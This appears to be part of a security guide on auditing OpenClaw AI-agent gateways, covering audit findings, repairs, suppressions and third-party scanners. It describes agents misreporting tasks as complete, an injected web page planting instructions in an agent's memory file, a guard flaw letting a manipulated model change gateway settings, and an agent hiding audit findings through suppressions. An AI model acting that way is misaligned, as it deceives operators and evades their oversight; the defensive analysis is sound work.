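| `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | warn | warn | possible warn |
| `gateway.trusted_proxies_missing` | – | – | possible warn |
| **Critical findings** | **5** | **4** | **0** |

The table leaves out findings that depend on other settings. For example, if the agent has tools for updates or scheduled jobs, the audit reports another critical finding, `security.exposure.open_groups_with_control_plane_tools`, which also remains after `--fix`.

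The automatic repair fixes the Discord problem and the two file problems but leaves the Telegram DM policy unchanged. A stranger who finds the bot can still ask it to run a shell command on the server, so both exposure findings stay critical.

On an older release, the same repair could look more successful than it was. According to it-huset's *Phase 3 — Security*, `open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` dates to version 2026.2.22, and the first version of that check covered only group policies. After `--fix` closed Discord, the finding would have disappeared, leaving `channels.telegram.dm.open` as the main sign that strangers could still reach the shell.

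Because the command repairs first and audits second, an operator who starts with `--fix` sees only the third column of the table. This command from OpenClaw prints whether the repairs succeeded and how many findings remain:

```bash
openclaw security audit --fix --json | jq '{fix: .fix.ok, summary: .report.summary}'
```

In the example, `fix` would be `true` even with four critical findings. The value shows only that the repairs ran, and doesn't reflect problems that `--fix` doesn't try to repair.

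Telegram stays open while the operator works on the rest, so it makes sense to shut everything first. The rollback plan in OpenClaw's exposure runbook disables private messages, blocks shell commands and returns the gateway to loopback. It doesn't change group policies, so an open Discord server would stay open. The following settings add that missing step for the two channels in the example:

```json5
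{
  channels: {
    telegram: { dmPolicy: "disabled", groupPolicy: "disabled" },
    discord: { dmPolicy: "disabled", groupPolicy: "disabled" },
  },
  tools: {
    exec: { security: "deny", ask: "always" },
    elevated: { enabled: false },
  },
}
```

The operator can then apply the permanent settings: their own numeric ID on each channel, a loopback bind and a new random token. Someone who manages the server from another computer should open and test an SSH tunnel before changing the bind, or they will lose access to the web interface.

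The runbook recommends widening one control at a time and testing after each change. In the example, the operator would send a message from their own Telegram account, which should work, and one from an account that isn't on the list, which should get no reply. They should also confirm that each channel reaches only the intended agent, and that powerful tools either require approval or don't run.

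### When a closed group falls silent

`--fix` changes the Discord policy to `allowlist` but doesn't add any servers to the list. According to it-huset, since version 2026.2.22 an allowlist policy with no listed groups blocks every group message. The bot in the example therefore stops answering anyone on Discord, including the operator. This can look like a fault, but restoring the `open` policy brings back the original problem. The right remedy is to list the server and the people who may use the agent there.

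On some channels, `openclaw doctor` warns when `groupPolicy` is set to `allowlist` but `groupAllowFrom` is empty, which blocks group messages. OpenClaw's *fix(doctor): detect groupPolicy=allowlist with empty groupAllowFrom* added the warning after release 2026.2.26 because the gateway was dropping these messages and recording this only in a detailed log entry. The warning doesn't cover Discord, Slack or Google Chat, which control group access through lists of servers, channels or spaces.

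Other channels behave differently after the repair:

- **Telegram** falls back to the private-message list, `allowFrom`. If that list still contains `"*"`, any member of a listed group can trigger the agent. The operator should remove the wildcard even if the bot will only be used in groups.
- **iMessage, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and IRC** don't fall back to `allowFrom`. The operator has to fill in `groupAllowFrom`, or nobody gets through.
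- **WhatsApp** gets special treatment. If the configuration has no `allowFrom`, `--fix` copies the stored list of approved senders into `groupAllowFrom`. This is much narrower than an open group, but it gives people whom the operator approved for private messages explicit permission to use the agent in groups too. The operator should read the new list and delete anyone who doesn't need that access.

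### Replacing secrets that others could read

Changing a file's mode to 600 stops other users from reading it but doesn't remove copies already made. In the example, other users of the server may have copied the gateway token and any other secrets in the configuration file. Strangers on Telegram could also have used the agent to read the login profiles, even those already set to mode 600.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists the secrets to replace if they may have leaked:

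1. The gateway's token or password.
2. The copies that other machines use to connect, such as `gateway.remote.token`.
3. Credentials for outside services, including WhatsApp, Slack, Discord and model providers.

The operator should close the open channels and correct the permissions before replacing any secrets, because otherwise anyone who could read the old secrets can read the new ones. They also need to revoke each old key with the service that issued it, since deleting a key from a file doesn't stop it from working. A new gateway token takes effect without a restart if the login mode stays the same, but changing a password that the gateway reads from an environment variable requires one.

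The example's configuration file was writable as well as readable, so someone may have changed a setting, and replacing secrets isn't enough. OpenClaw advises reviewing the relevant conversations and logs, along with recent changes to bind and login settings, DM and group policies, elevated tools and plugins, before running another deep audit.

How much to replace depends on who had access. On a laptop with a single user account and no open channels, loose file permissions have probably exposed nothing, though replacing the gateway token takes only a minute. In the example, two groups of people had access for an unknown length of time, so the operator should replace everything on the list.

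### Accepting a finding with a suppression

Some findings remain after a sensible repair. A suppression removes an accepted finding from the active report. For the multi-user warning in the example, it could look like this:

```json5
{
  security: {
    audit: {
      suppressions: [
        {
          checkId: "security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic",
          detailIncludes: "<words copied from the finding's detail>",
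          reason: "Only my Discord ID can trigger the agent. Review if I add anyone.",
        },
      ],
    },
  },
}
```

The `checkId` must match exactly, so one entry can't hide a whole family of checks. `titleIncludes` and `detailIncludes` can narrow the match to findings that contain certain words, regardless of case. The `reason` is for whoever reads the configuration later.

A suppressed finding no longer appears in the summary or the main list, but the JSON output keeps it under `suppressedFindings`. The report also gains an `info` finding, `security.audit.suppressions.active`, which operators can't suppress, so anyone who receives the report can tell that it is filtered. Each setting whose name begins with "dangerous" produces its own finding, so suppressing one by its detail doesn't hide the others.

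The matching rules can still hide more than the operator meant to accept. OpenClaw's example accepts a warning about plugin tools if the detail includes "Enabled extension plugins: gbrain". If the operator later installs a second plugin and the detail lists it after `gbrain`, the text still matches, so the warning stays hidden even though it now covers the new plugin.

Severity isn't part of the match either. Suppose an operator suppresses the `gateway.http.no_auth` warning on a loopback gateway by check ID alone. If the gateway later listens on the network, the finding becomes critical but stays suppressed. The operator should review `suppressedFindings` after every significant change as if those findings were new.

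The runbook's rule about resolving every critical finding has limits, because a few can't disappear while the feature is in use. The operator has to judge those, like the warnings, by their conditions:

| Finding | Reasonable to accept if | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|
| `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | Only people inside one trust boundary can trigger the agent | Someone joins the list |
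| `gateway.trusted_proxies_missing` | There is no reverse proxy | The operator installs one |
| `plugins.tools_reachable_permissive_policy` | The operator trusts the plugin with every agent that can use it | Any plugin changes |
| `gateway.trusted_proxy_auth` (critical) | The proxy is the only way in and logs users in correctly | The proxy or firewall changes |
| `channels.telegram.dm.open` (critical) | The bot is public on purpose and has very limited tools | The agent gets another tool |

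Accepting a warning can be safer than clearing it. The audit that it-huset published had one warning, `gateway.trusted_proxies_missing`, on a loopback gateway with no proxy. Adding `127.0.0.1` to `gateway.trustedProxies` would have cleared the warning, but the gateway would then have trusted the `X-Forwarded-For` header from any program on the machine, including a command run by a manipulated agent. With the list empty, the gateway ignores the header, so nobody can use it to fake an address.

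### When to run the audit again

Besides the configuration changes and new network exposure that OpenClaw names, several other events call for a new audit:

| Event | Why the old report is out of date |
|---|---|
| An OpenClaw update | The new version may add checks, drop them or change their severity |
| A new or updated plugin or skill | The deep audit hasn't scanned the new code |
| A new channel, group or approved sender | More people may be able to reach the agent |
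| A change to a proxy, tunnel or container | The gateway may be reachable by another route |
| A restored backup or repaired configuration | The file may have old settings or looser permissions, as in the recovery bug that GitLab lists |
| A suspected break-in | Someone may have changed the settings |

A deep audit is better for most of these events. After a change that affects remote access, the operator should also repeat the test from an outside machine.

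Regular audits catch changes that nobody noticed. OpenClaw's *healthcheck skill*, a set of instructions for having an agent audit its host, suggests daily or weekly audits and requires the user's explicit consent before the agent schedules them. It uses the gateway's own scheduler, but the operating system's scheduler is more reliable because it runs the audit even if the gateway has stopped, and it doesn't need the agent. Weekly audits are probably enough for a personal gateway whose settings rarely change.

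### Comparing two reports

Saved JSON reports make it easy to find what has changed. The commands below create a new deep report and compare it with the one from the first audit:

```bash
cd ~/openclaw-audit
openclaw security audit --deep --json > deep-new.json
for report in deep deep-new; do
  jq -r '.findings[] | [.severity, .checkId, .detail] | @tsv' $report.json | sort > $report.txt
done
diff deep.txt deep-new.txt
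```

Lines that begin with `<` appear only in the old report, and those that begin with `>` only in the new one. The comparison includes each finding's detail because a finding can keep its name while its cause changes. In the example, the two permission findings should appear with `<` after `--fix`. An exposure finding may appear twice, once with each sign, if its detail no longer mentions Discord.

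Output from `--fix --json` has a different structure. Its findings are under `.report.findings`, so the `jq` command above needs that path.

A finding that has disappeared isn't necessarily fixed. Before crossing it off, the operator should rule out these explanations:

- A suppression now hides it.
- One report comes from a plain audit and the other from a deep audit.
- The audit couldn't look up a secret, which it records under `secretDiagnostics`.
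- The new version no longer has the check. For example, *Security audit command reference* lists `logging.redact_off`, a warning about switched-off log redaction, but the December catalogue doesn't.

For an update, the cleanest comparison comes from running the audit immediately before and immediately after, with no other changes in between.

### An audit of nine healthcare machines

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) follows findings from discovery to repair across nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine in Google Cloud. Maiti's team gave another OpenClaw agent, named Tony, SSH access to all nine machines instead of using the built-in audit.

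Tony looked for four kinds of problem: exposed credentials, loose file permissions, differences in security settings between machines, and agents without the current rules against prompt injection. The first audit of the whole fleet took place on 11 March 2026. The last column below compares its findings with OpenClaw's December catalogue.

| Severity | Finding | Status | Would the built-in audit report it? |
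|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 credentials in one machine's `.bashrc` | Removed the same day | No |
| High | `openclaw.json` with mode 664 | Set to 600 the same day | Yes, and `--fix` would repair it |
| High | `openclaw.json` with mode 644 | Set to 600 the same day | Yes, and `--fix` would repair it |
| High | A key for Amazon's model service in another machine's `.bashrc` | Removed the same day | No |
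| Medium (four findings) | `.env` files in agents' workspaces on two machines, some with tokens | Still open | No |

The four high-severity findings were on three machines. The other six had nothing above low severity.

The two permission problems are similar to those in the example, so the case is good evidence that such mistakes occur on professionally managed servers. The team had introduced a hardened machine image in February and a second one two days before the audit, but some machines still had files with loose permissions. Maiti attributes this kind of gap to machines becoming inconsistent as people apply a measure to one and miss another.

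The word "remediated" overstates the repairs, which were only half done by the standard of OpenClaw's incident instructions. The team removed the credentials from `.bashrc`. It also saved backups, and any made before the removal still contain the keys. The paper doesn't report that the keys were replaced, although other programs on those machines could have read them.

The six clean results also rest on Tony's scans. The paper describes no second method that could have found anything Tony missed, and the post-repair check was part of the same automated procedure. The study covers one company and one author's own system, so it can't show how common these findings are elsewhere.

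Maiti's team placed three limits on the auditing agent:

- Its cloud account could manage the fleet but had restricted rights to change access policies.
- Its own credentials had mode 600.
- Google Cloud recorded its administrative actions in logs that it couldn't alter or delete.

These limits help more with investigating misuse than with preventing it. Cloud logs of administrative actions don't normally include each command run inside a machine over SSH, where Tony did most of its work. Maiti acknowledges that anyone who took over Tony would get SSH access to the whole fleet, and suggests using ordinary non-agent scanners, or separate systems for scanning and repair.

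### Should an agent audit its own gateway?

Many operators don't know what a bind address is, so it can be useful to let an agent explain a finding, look up the relevant setting and write the exact command. OpenClaw's healthcheck skill lays out the project's intended procedure for this. The agent starts with read-only checks, including a deep audit. It then presents a plan with a way to undo each step, asks for approval before every change, stops if the output is unexpected, and runs the audit again at the end.

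These safeguards are instructions to a model. By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands without an approval prompt, so nothing outside the model enforces the skill's consent requirement. A security review on skills.sh, a directory of agent skills, rates the skill as medium risk for a similar reason: the skill requires confirmation, but it also directs the agent to change firewalls, user accounts and services.

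OpenClaw agents can have a tool called `gateway` that changes the gateway's configuration. A guard is supposed to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but it failed in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the guard relied on a manually maintained list of forbidden settings, which was not updated to cover all the new settings OpenClaw gained. A model influenced by a prompt injection could then make unsafe changes to command execution, network behaviour or the operator's policies, and the changes survived a restart.

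The project had already tried to repair the list. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* describes an earlier gap in the same guard, which left sandbox rules, plugin activation and gateway login unprotected. Version 2026.4.20 extended the list to cover them. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of settings that the agent may change, and the guard now refuses changes to any others. New settings are therefore protected by default.

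The advisory rates the later flaw high severity (8.8), although only an agent with the owner's tool could trigger it. Its reasoning that "the model/agent is not a trusted principal" also applies to audits. Even when an owner's request is genuine, the agent acting on it may be following instructions from a web page it read earlier.

The fix covers only one route. An agent that runs shell commands outside a sandbox can still edit `openclaw.json` directly, and could also add a suppression. According to an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation, adding a suppression required approval unless the operator had switched approvals off. The newest copy says that suppressions follow the ordinary approval rules for commands, and warns that inspecting a command's text doesn't reliably protect the configuration. With the default settings, a manipulated agent could therefore hide a finding without an approval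 prompt, though a report the operator ran would still include the notice about active suppressions.

An agent's report on its own work is also weak evidence. Maiti notes that Shapira and colleagues saw agents report tasks as complete when the system's state showed they were not.

It is safer for the operator to run the audit in a terminal and give the agent a copy of the report, with secrets removed, to explain. The agent can draft the changes, and the operator can apply them and run the audit again. Enforcing this arrangement requires denying the agent the `gateway` tool and keeping its commands in a sandbox that can't write to the state directory, so that it can't make the changes itself.

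## How much an audit catches and how often it is wrong

After the operator has repaired or accepted every finding, any remaining problem in the installation is one the audit didn't report. It may be in OpenClaw's code, in text that the agent treats as its own instructions, or in behaviour that appears only while the agent works. The audit can also report a problem that isn't there.

### Flaws in the gateway's own code

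OSV's *OpenClaw improperly parses X-Forwarded-For behind trusted proxies allows client IP spoofing* describes a flaw in versions up to 2026.2.19-2. When a request came through a trusted proxy, the gateway took the sender's address from the left end of the `X-Forwarded-For` header.

Suppose a stranger at 203.0.113.9 sends a request with this header already set to 127.0.0.1. Some proxies append the real address to any existing value, so the gateway receives `127.0.0.1, 203.0.113.9`. It reads the first address and may treat the stranger as a program on its own machine. The flaw could affect login rate limits and other decisions that depend on the sender's address.

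This problem affected only gateways with configured trusted proxies, so an operator who had filled in `gateway.trustedProxies` correctly could be exposed without the audit reporting it. The proxy could prevent the attack by overwriting the header, as OpenClaw recommended, but the plain audit doesn't read the proxy's configuration. As with CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked, the fix was an update, this time to version 2026.2.21.

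Comparing version numbers can reveal flaws that somebody has already reported. CoChat's *Carapace For OpenClaw*, a third-party audit tool, downloads a community list of more than 80 advisories and checks the gateway's version against them. This check can't detect a flaw that isn't on the list.

### Harmful text in files the agent trusts

An agent's workspace contains text files such as `AGENTS.md` (standing instructions), `SOUL.md` (character) and `MEMORY.md` (long-term notes). In early 2026, OpenClaw didn't check the content of these files before putting them into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The audit didn't search them for prompt injections either.

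*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill that told the agent to modify `MEMORY.md`. The paper doesn't call the skill malicious, but it warns that an attacker could use the same method to influence later sessions.

For example, the operator asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page tells the agent to remember that all invoices need a copy sent to a certain address. The agent saves this to `MEMORY.md`. A week later, in a new conversation, the model receives the sentence as part of the agent's memory, with no sign that it came from the web page. Because the agent made the change under the operator's account, the file can still have mode 600 and the right owner, and so pass all the permission checks.

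*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security tool that stores cryptographic hashes of `openclaw.json`, `AGENTS.md` and `SOUL.md` and reports any unauthorized change. This suits files that rarely change, but it would be less useful for `MEMORY.md`, which changes in normal use, so somebody has to read the new text. If the workspace is in a Git repository, `git diff` shows changes to tracked files since the last commit. The operator should also check recent commits, because the agent may have committed a change itself.

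### Behaviour that appears only while the agent runs

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects security reports from OpenClaw users and developers. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours. Another user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, then found it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

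An audit the evening before either incident could at most have shown that a safeguard was missing, not what the agent was going to do. Carapace, for instance, has a rule that reports when OpenClaw's detection of repeated tool calls is off.

A tool has to examine logs or intercept actions as they happen to detect the behaviour itself. In one example from Liu and colleagues, ClawKeeper scanned 228 logged events and found a chat message telling the agent to forget its security restrictions and open a private key file. Such a scan can reveal an attack afterwards if the log contains enough detail.

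Nian and colleagues also report tests of Aegis, a program that examines each tool call before it runs. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms. Two of these researchers developed Aegis. Attackers who study its rules may also find ways past it that the 48 test cases did not cover.

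### The estimate of 6 issues out of 37

The independent guide that counted more than 70 check IDs also estimated that, as of early 2026, the audit could detect about 6 of 37 documented OpenClaw issues, or 16%.

The guide's list consists mainly of numbered reports from OpenClaw's public issue tracker. For each one, the guide either names a check that would detect the problem or explains why the audit can't. These are the six entries it counts as detectable:

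| Entry | Matching check |
|---|---|
| State directory writable by its group after an installation with `sudo` | `fs.state_dir.perms_group_writable` |
| Session transcripts with mode 644 | `fs.sessions_store.perms_readable` |
| Secrets in the configuration file | `config.secrets.gateway_password_in_config` |
| Browser control with an optional login | `browser.control_no_auth` and a related check |
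| Gateway exposure in general | Several `gateway.` checks |
| Badly configured channels in general | The `channels.` checks and one exposure check |

The last two entries are broad categories rather than individual issues. The guide's table of undetectable problems has 19 entries, although its text gives a total of about 31. The two tables therefore account for only 25 of the 37 issues.

The guide got the 16% by comparing a list of issues with a list of checks, so the figure is not a detection rate. Measuring one would require setting up installations with known faults, running the audit on each and counting the faults it reported. People use an issue tracker to report bugs in the software, so most of the listed issues are code flaws. Someone who accidentally leaves a Telegram bot open to strangers has no reason to file an issue. The same audit could score much higher against a list of 37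 common configuration mistakes.

It isn't always clear whether a problem is a code flaw or a bad setting. The transcripts had mode 644 because the code created them with loose permissions. The audit can detect those permissions on the operator's disk, but not a bug that doesn't affect the files or configuration it reads.

Later checks have also made the estimate out of date. Even in early 2026, the guide noted new checks for sandboxes, HTTP access and the origin of add-ons. Release 2026.2.22 added the main check for open groups with powerful tools, and the beta of 2026.2.24 added the test for gateways with several users. The list of undetectable issues included credentials that had accidentally become the word "undefined". By December, `gateway.token_placeholder_value` and `gateway.password_placeholder_value` could detect that mistake in the gateway's own login secrets.

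Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring a detection rate when they tested their own tool, ClawKeeper, on 20 cases of exploitable misconfigurations from a benchmark they also built. ClawKeeper handled 85% of the cases successfully, and the best competing tool handled 65%. With only 20 cases, ClawKeeper's true success rate on similar problems could be from about 62% to 97%. The researchers didn't test OpenClaw's built-in audit.

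### What users and developers reported

The study by Akhond and colleagues at York University in Canada gives a broader picture of the problems people encounter. It covers 180 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and 162 Reddit posts from a collection spanning January to July 2026. The researchers labelled the problems using Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could receive several labels, and they assigned 521 in total.

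The first two columns below give the study's results. The third is an inference from what OpenClaw's audit and similar tools check, because the researchers didn't test any audit.

| Category | Labels | Could a settings check help? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 (35.3%) | Often. It can find open channels and missing logins, but not a bug that skips a permission test. |
| Exposure of data | 96 (18.4%) | Sometimes. It can find readable files, but not a model that repeats a password in its answer. |
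| Injection | 87 (16.7%) | Rarely. It can only encourage settings that limit the damage. |
| Unsafe execution | 61 (11.7%) | Sometimes. It can find add-ons without a fixed version, but may miss malicious ones. |
| Secrets | 35 (6.7%) | Sometimes. It can find some passwords stored as plain text. |
| Network | 22 (4.2%) | Sometimes. It can find an unsafe bind, but not a flaw in how the software makes requests. |
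| Resources | 18 (3.5%) | Rarely. It can only find that a limit is missing. |
| Monitoring | 18 (3.5%) | Rarely. It can check some log settings, but not whether the log is detailed enough to explain an incident. |

Access is the largest category, with 35.3% of the problems, and probably the one where a settings check can help most. An audit may not catch all of them, because some are errors in the gateway's permission code, such as the earlier flaw in the `/allowlist` command, and need an update to fix.

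OpenClaw's audit would probably catch only some of the problems described in one Reddit post: a gateway open without access control, a disabled sandbox, plain-text credentials, weak password requirements and missing audit logs. It could probably report the open gateway and a short password. It might not report the disabled sandbox, because running commands on the host is an intended default. It would detect only some kinds of plain-text credentials.

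Of the 521 labels, 329 came from Reddit, where people mostly describe their own installations, and 192 came from GitHub, where reports more often concern the code. If every GitHub label required a code change, a settings check could address at most 63% of the total. The real share must be lower, since many Reddit posts concern prompt injection or the agent's behaviour while running. This is still more favourable than the guide's 16%, probably mainly because the guide's list came from the issue tracker.

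These numbers measure what people reported, not how often problems occur. Some posts describe fears rather than incidents, and the researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit each weakness. The Reddit sample may also be incomplete. Two language models narrowed more than 25,000 posts to 1,218 candidates, which people then reviewed. The researchers checked 200 rejected posts and found none that belonged in the study, but that check alone doesn't rule out that about 1.5% of the rejected posts were relevant. That would be roughly 350 posts, twice as many as the study includes.

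Reddit users' advice also goes beyond settings. Of the 543 suggestions Akhond and colleagues extracted from the comments, 27% were about limiting access, the most common kind. An audit can check part of that. Another 14% were about monitoring and defences while the agent runs.

### 680 findings, most of them probably false

Agent Audit is a separate tool that searches the source code and configuration of agent software for security flaws. Nian and colleagues ran version 0.18.2 on OpenClaw's code and got 680 findings. An automatic filter classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of those concerned the broad powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives plugins.

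The filter removed 615 findings and left 65. The paper lists 31 of these as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. If the filter was right to remove the other 615, between 5% and 10% of the original findings were correct.

Even a confirmed finding may reflect intended design. Of the 65 remaining findings, 58 concerned credentials, including direct access to the macOS Keychain, where the system stores passwords. The paper attributes these to OpenClaw's design as a personal assistant that works with the system's credential stores. The other seven concerned code execution. One was a community skill that downloaded a script and ran it immediately, which is risky under almost any design.

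The tool performed much better on its developers' own benchmark. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, tested it on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, alongside two general code scanners:

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Agent Audit found 95% of the vulnerabilities, and 87% of its findings were correct. (Bandit's results add up to 37 vulnerabilities rather than 42, so its row isn't fully comparable.)

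The drop from 87% to 10% or less has several likely causes. The benchmark's samples were chosen because they contain vulnerabilities or otherwise test a scanner, while most code in a large working project is harmless. Agent Audit is also designed mainly for Python. It only searches for text patterns in TypeScript, the language of OpenClaw's audit code, and does not trace how data moves through the program. Both vulnerabilities it missed in the benchmark were in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown.

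The third reason is OpenClaw's trust model, which intentionally gives plugins the gateway's full powers. A general scanner can't take that intention into account. OpenClaw also closes reports about problems that matter only on a public website, such as a loopback gateway not telling browsers to require encryption. Whether a finding is false therefore depends partly on which risks the project and the operator have accepted.

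An older version of Agent Audit reported 617 findings in six other well-known agent projects, 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. Given the OpenClaw result, 617 is a poor estimate of the number of real flaws in those projects.

Neither these figures nor the error rates of the skill scanners discussed earlier give a false-alarm rate for OpenClaw's built-in audit, which inspects an installation instead of searching the whole source code. But the audit has at least one well-documented false alarm.

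### The proxy warning on ordinary installations

In the April 2026 code, the audit reports `gateway.trusted_proxies_missing` under three conditions:

1. The gateway listens on loopback.
2. The web interface is on.
3. The list of trusted proxies is empty.

The code treats all three as defaults and doesn't test whether a reverse proxy exists, so a new local installation without one produces the warning. The warning's text is accurate, because its advice to configure trusted proxies applies only to operators who use a proxy, but most people at home have nothing to fix.

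The warning also appears only with the safest bind setting, which is why the example installation may gain it after the repair.

The December catalogue still includes the check. A translated edition of the catalogue from OpenClaw describes the problem as proxy headers that are present but not trusted. This suggests a narrower rule, since requests to an ordinary local gateway don't normally have such headers. However, the plain audit reads configuration and files, not network traffic, so it couldn't detect the headers. The description may therefore explain the risk rather than the exact trigger. An operator can check how a particular version behaves by running the plain audit on a loopback gateway without a proxy.

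Other tools can repeat the false alarm and make it look more serious. ClawVitals' *NC-AUTH-001* takes its data from OpenClaw's audit and rates the same condition as high severity, although it labels the condition as expected on loopback installations without a proxy. Because both reports rely on the same test, the second does not independently confirm the first.

### What a single score hides

Some third-party tools reduce an audit to a score. Carapace starts at 100 and subtracts 25 points for each critical finding, 10 for high, 5 for medium and 2 for low. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 75 to 89 a B, 50 to 74 a C, 25 to 49 a D, and anything lower an F. Very different installations can get the same grade:

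| Findings | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One critical: anyone can message the bot | 75 | B |
| Five medium: a short token, no plugin allowlist, no log redaction, full mDNS announcements and included configuration files | 75 | B |
| Two critical: no sandbox for commands, and the agent can change the gateway's configuration | 50 | C |

The installation in the first row needs immediate attention, while the second could probably wait until the weekend. Here the score hides the most important difference between them, although CoChat argues that it makes risk visible at a glance.

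Carapace's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, is more useful because it is 2 if there is any critical finding, whatever the grade. A script that stops on this code would reject the installation in the first row despite its B.

Carapace's sample report shows a score of 30 out of 100 and a grade of D, but its listed deductions add up to 130 points, which should leave a score of zero and a grade of F.

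A fix can also raise the score without removing the danger. When the sandbox is disabled, Carapace recommends `non-main` mode, which would recover 25 points. But this mode doesn't normally cover private messages, so strangers could still use an open Telegram bot to run commands outside the sandbox.

ClawKeeper also scores installations. A report in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives one installation 83 out of 100 but lists a high-severity finding about the gateway's bind setting. An operator who looked only at the score could easily miss that finding.

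This finding is questionable, though. ClawKeeper flags a loopback setting that doesn't name an explicit address and recommends changing `gateway.bind` to 127.0.0.1, but the setting takes the mode name `loopback`. SecurityScorecard's advice had the same problem. If the installation used `loopback`, ClawKeeper marked down a correct setting and suggested an incorrect replacement. In that case, the finding wrongly lowered the score of 83, even if the score was too high for other reasons.

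Scores from different tools aren't comparable, because each tool uses a different baseline for what is normal. After the manual repairs described earlier, OpenClaw's audit should report no critical findings for the example installation. Carapace's published rules would probably produce at least two, for a grade of C at best, because commands still run outside a sandbox and the agent can still use the `gateway` tool. OpenClaw's result assumes a trusted operator. Carapace's stricter rules are a useful second opinion if the agent reads email or web pages from strangers.

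An audit tool's findings can depend on the mode it runs in. In results published by it-huset, a plain audit of a hardened installation found nothing critical, but adding `--deep` produced a critical finding about plugin code.

SpiderRating's *OpenClaw 2026.3.1 Security Evaluation* gives the release a B. The grade applies to the software itself, so a server with a public Telegram bot would get the same grade as a tightly restricted one. The evaluation includes a project health score of 9.2 out of 10, based partly on GitHub stars and recent activity. SpiderRating acknowledges that some of the 18 issues its first automated scan flagged were false positives.

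### The case for a built-in audit

The main advantage of OpenClaw's audit is that it takes very little effort, since the operator can repeat a single command after every update. Because the rules are fixed, the plain audit should give the same findings whenever the version, files and environment are the same. A difference between two reports therefore suggests that one of these has changed. A language model that reviews the same configuration twice may give two different answers.

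The audit's rules also reflect how OpenClaw works. To assess the risk of an open Discord room, for example, the audit has to check the group policy together with the agent's tools and sandbox mode. A general scanner would need the same product-specific rules. Without them, it can report false positives, such as the 615 likely ones from Agent Audit.

OpenClaw describes the plain audit as a check of configuration and files rather than a search for flaws in OpenClaw's own code, so the roughly 31 issues that the guide considers undetectable are mostly outside the audit's purpose. To address those issues, operators need updates, and developers need code reviews and penetration tests.

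An audit written by the project tends to reflect the project's assumptions, such as that shell access without approval prompts is acceptable. Someone with a different view of the risk has to check such defaults separately. The audit can also miss secrets outside its list of paths, such as the keys Maiti's fleet audit found in shell start-up files.

It is fairer to criticize the audit for mistakes within its own area, such as missing the readable WhatsApp session files on the installation described by it-huset. According to OpenClaw, the check for skills that link outside the workspace can also be incomplete, because it stops after 2,000 skill files or 40,000 directory visits. The audit then adds the warning `skills.workspace.scan_truncated`, which also covers folders it couldn't read. An operator who sees this warning knows that part of the workspace still needs checking, but the audit gave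 no sign that it had missed the WhatsApp files.
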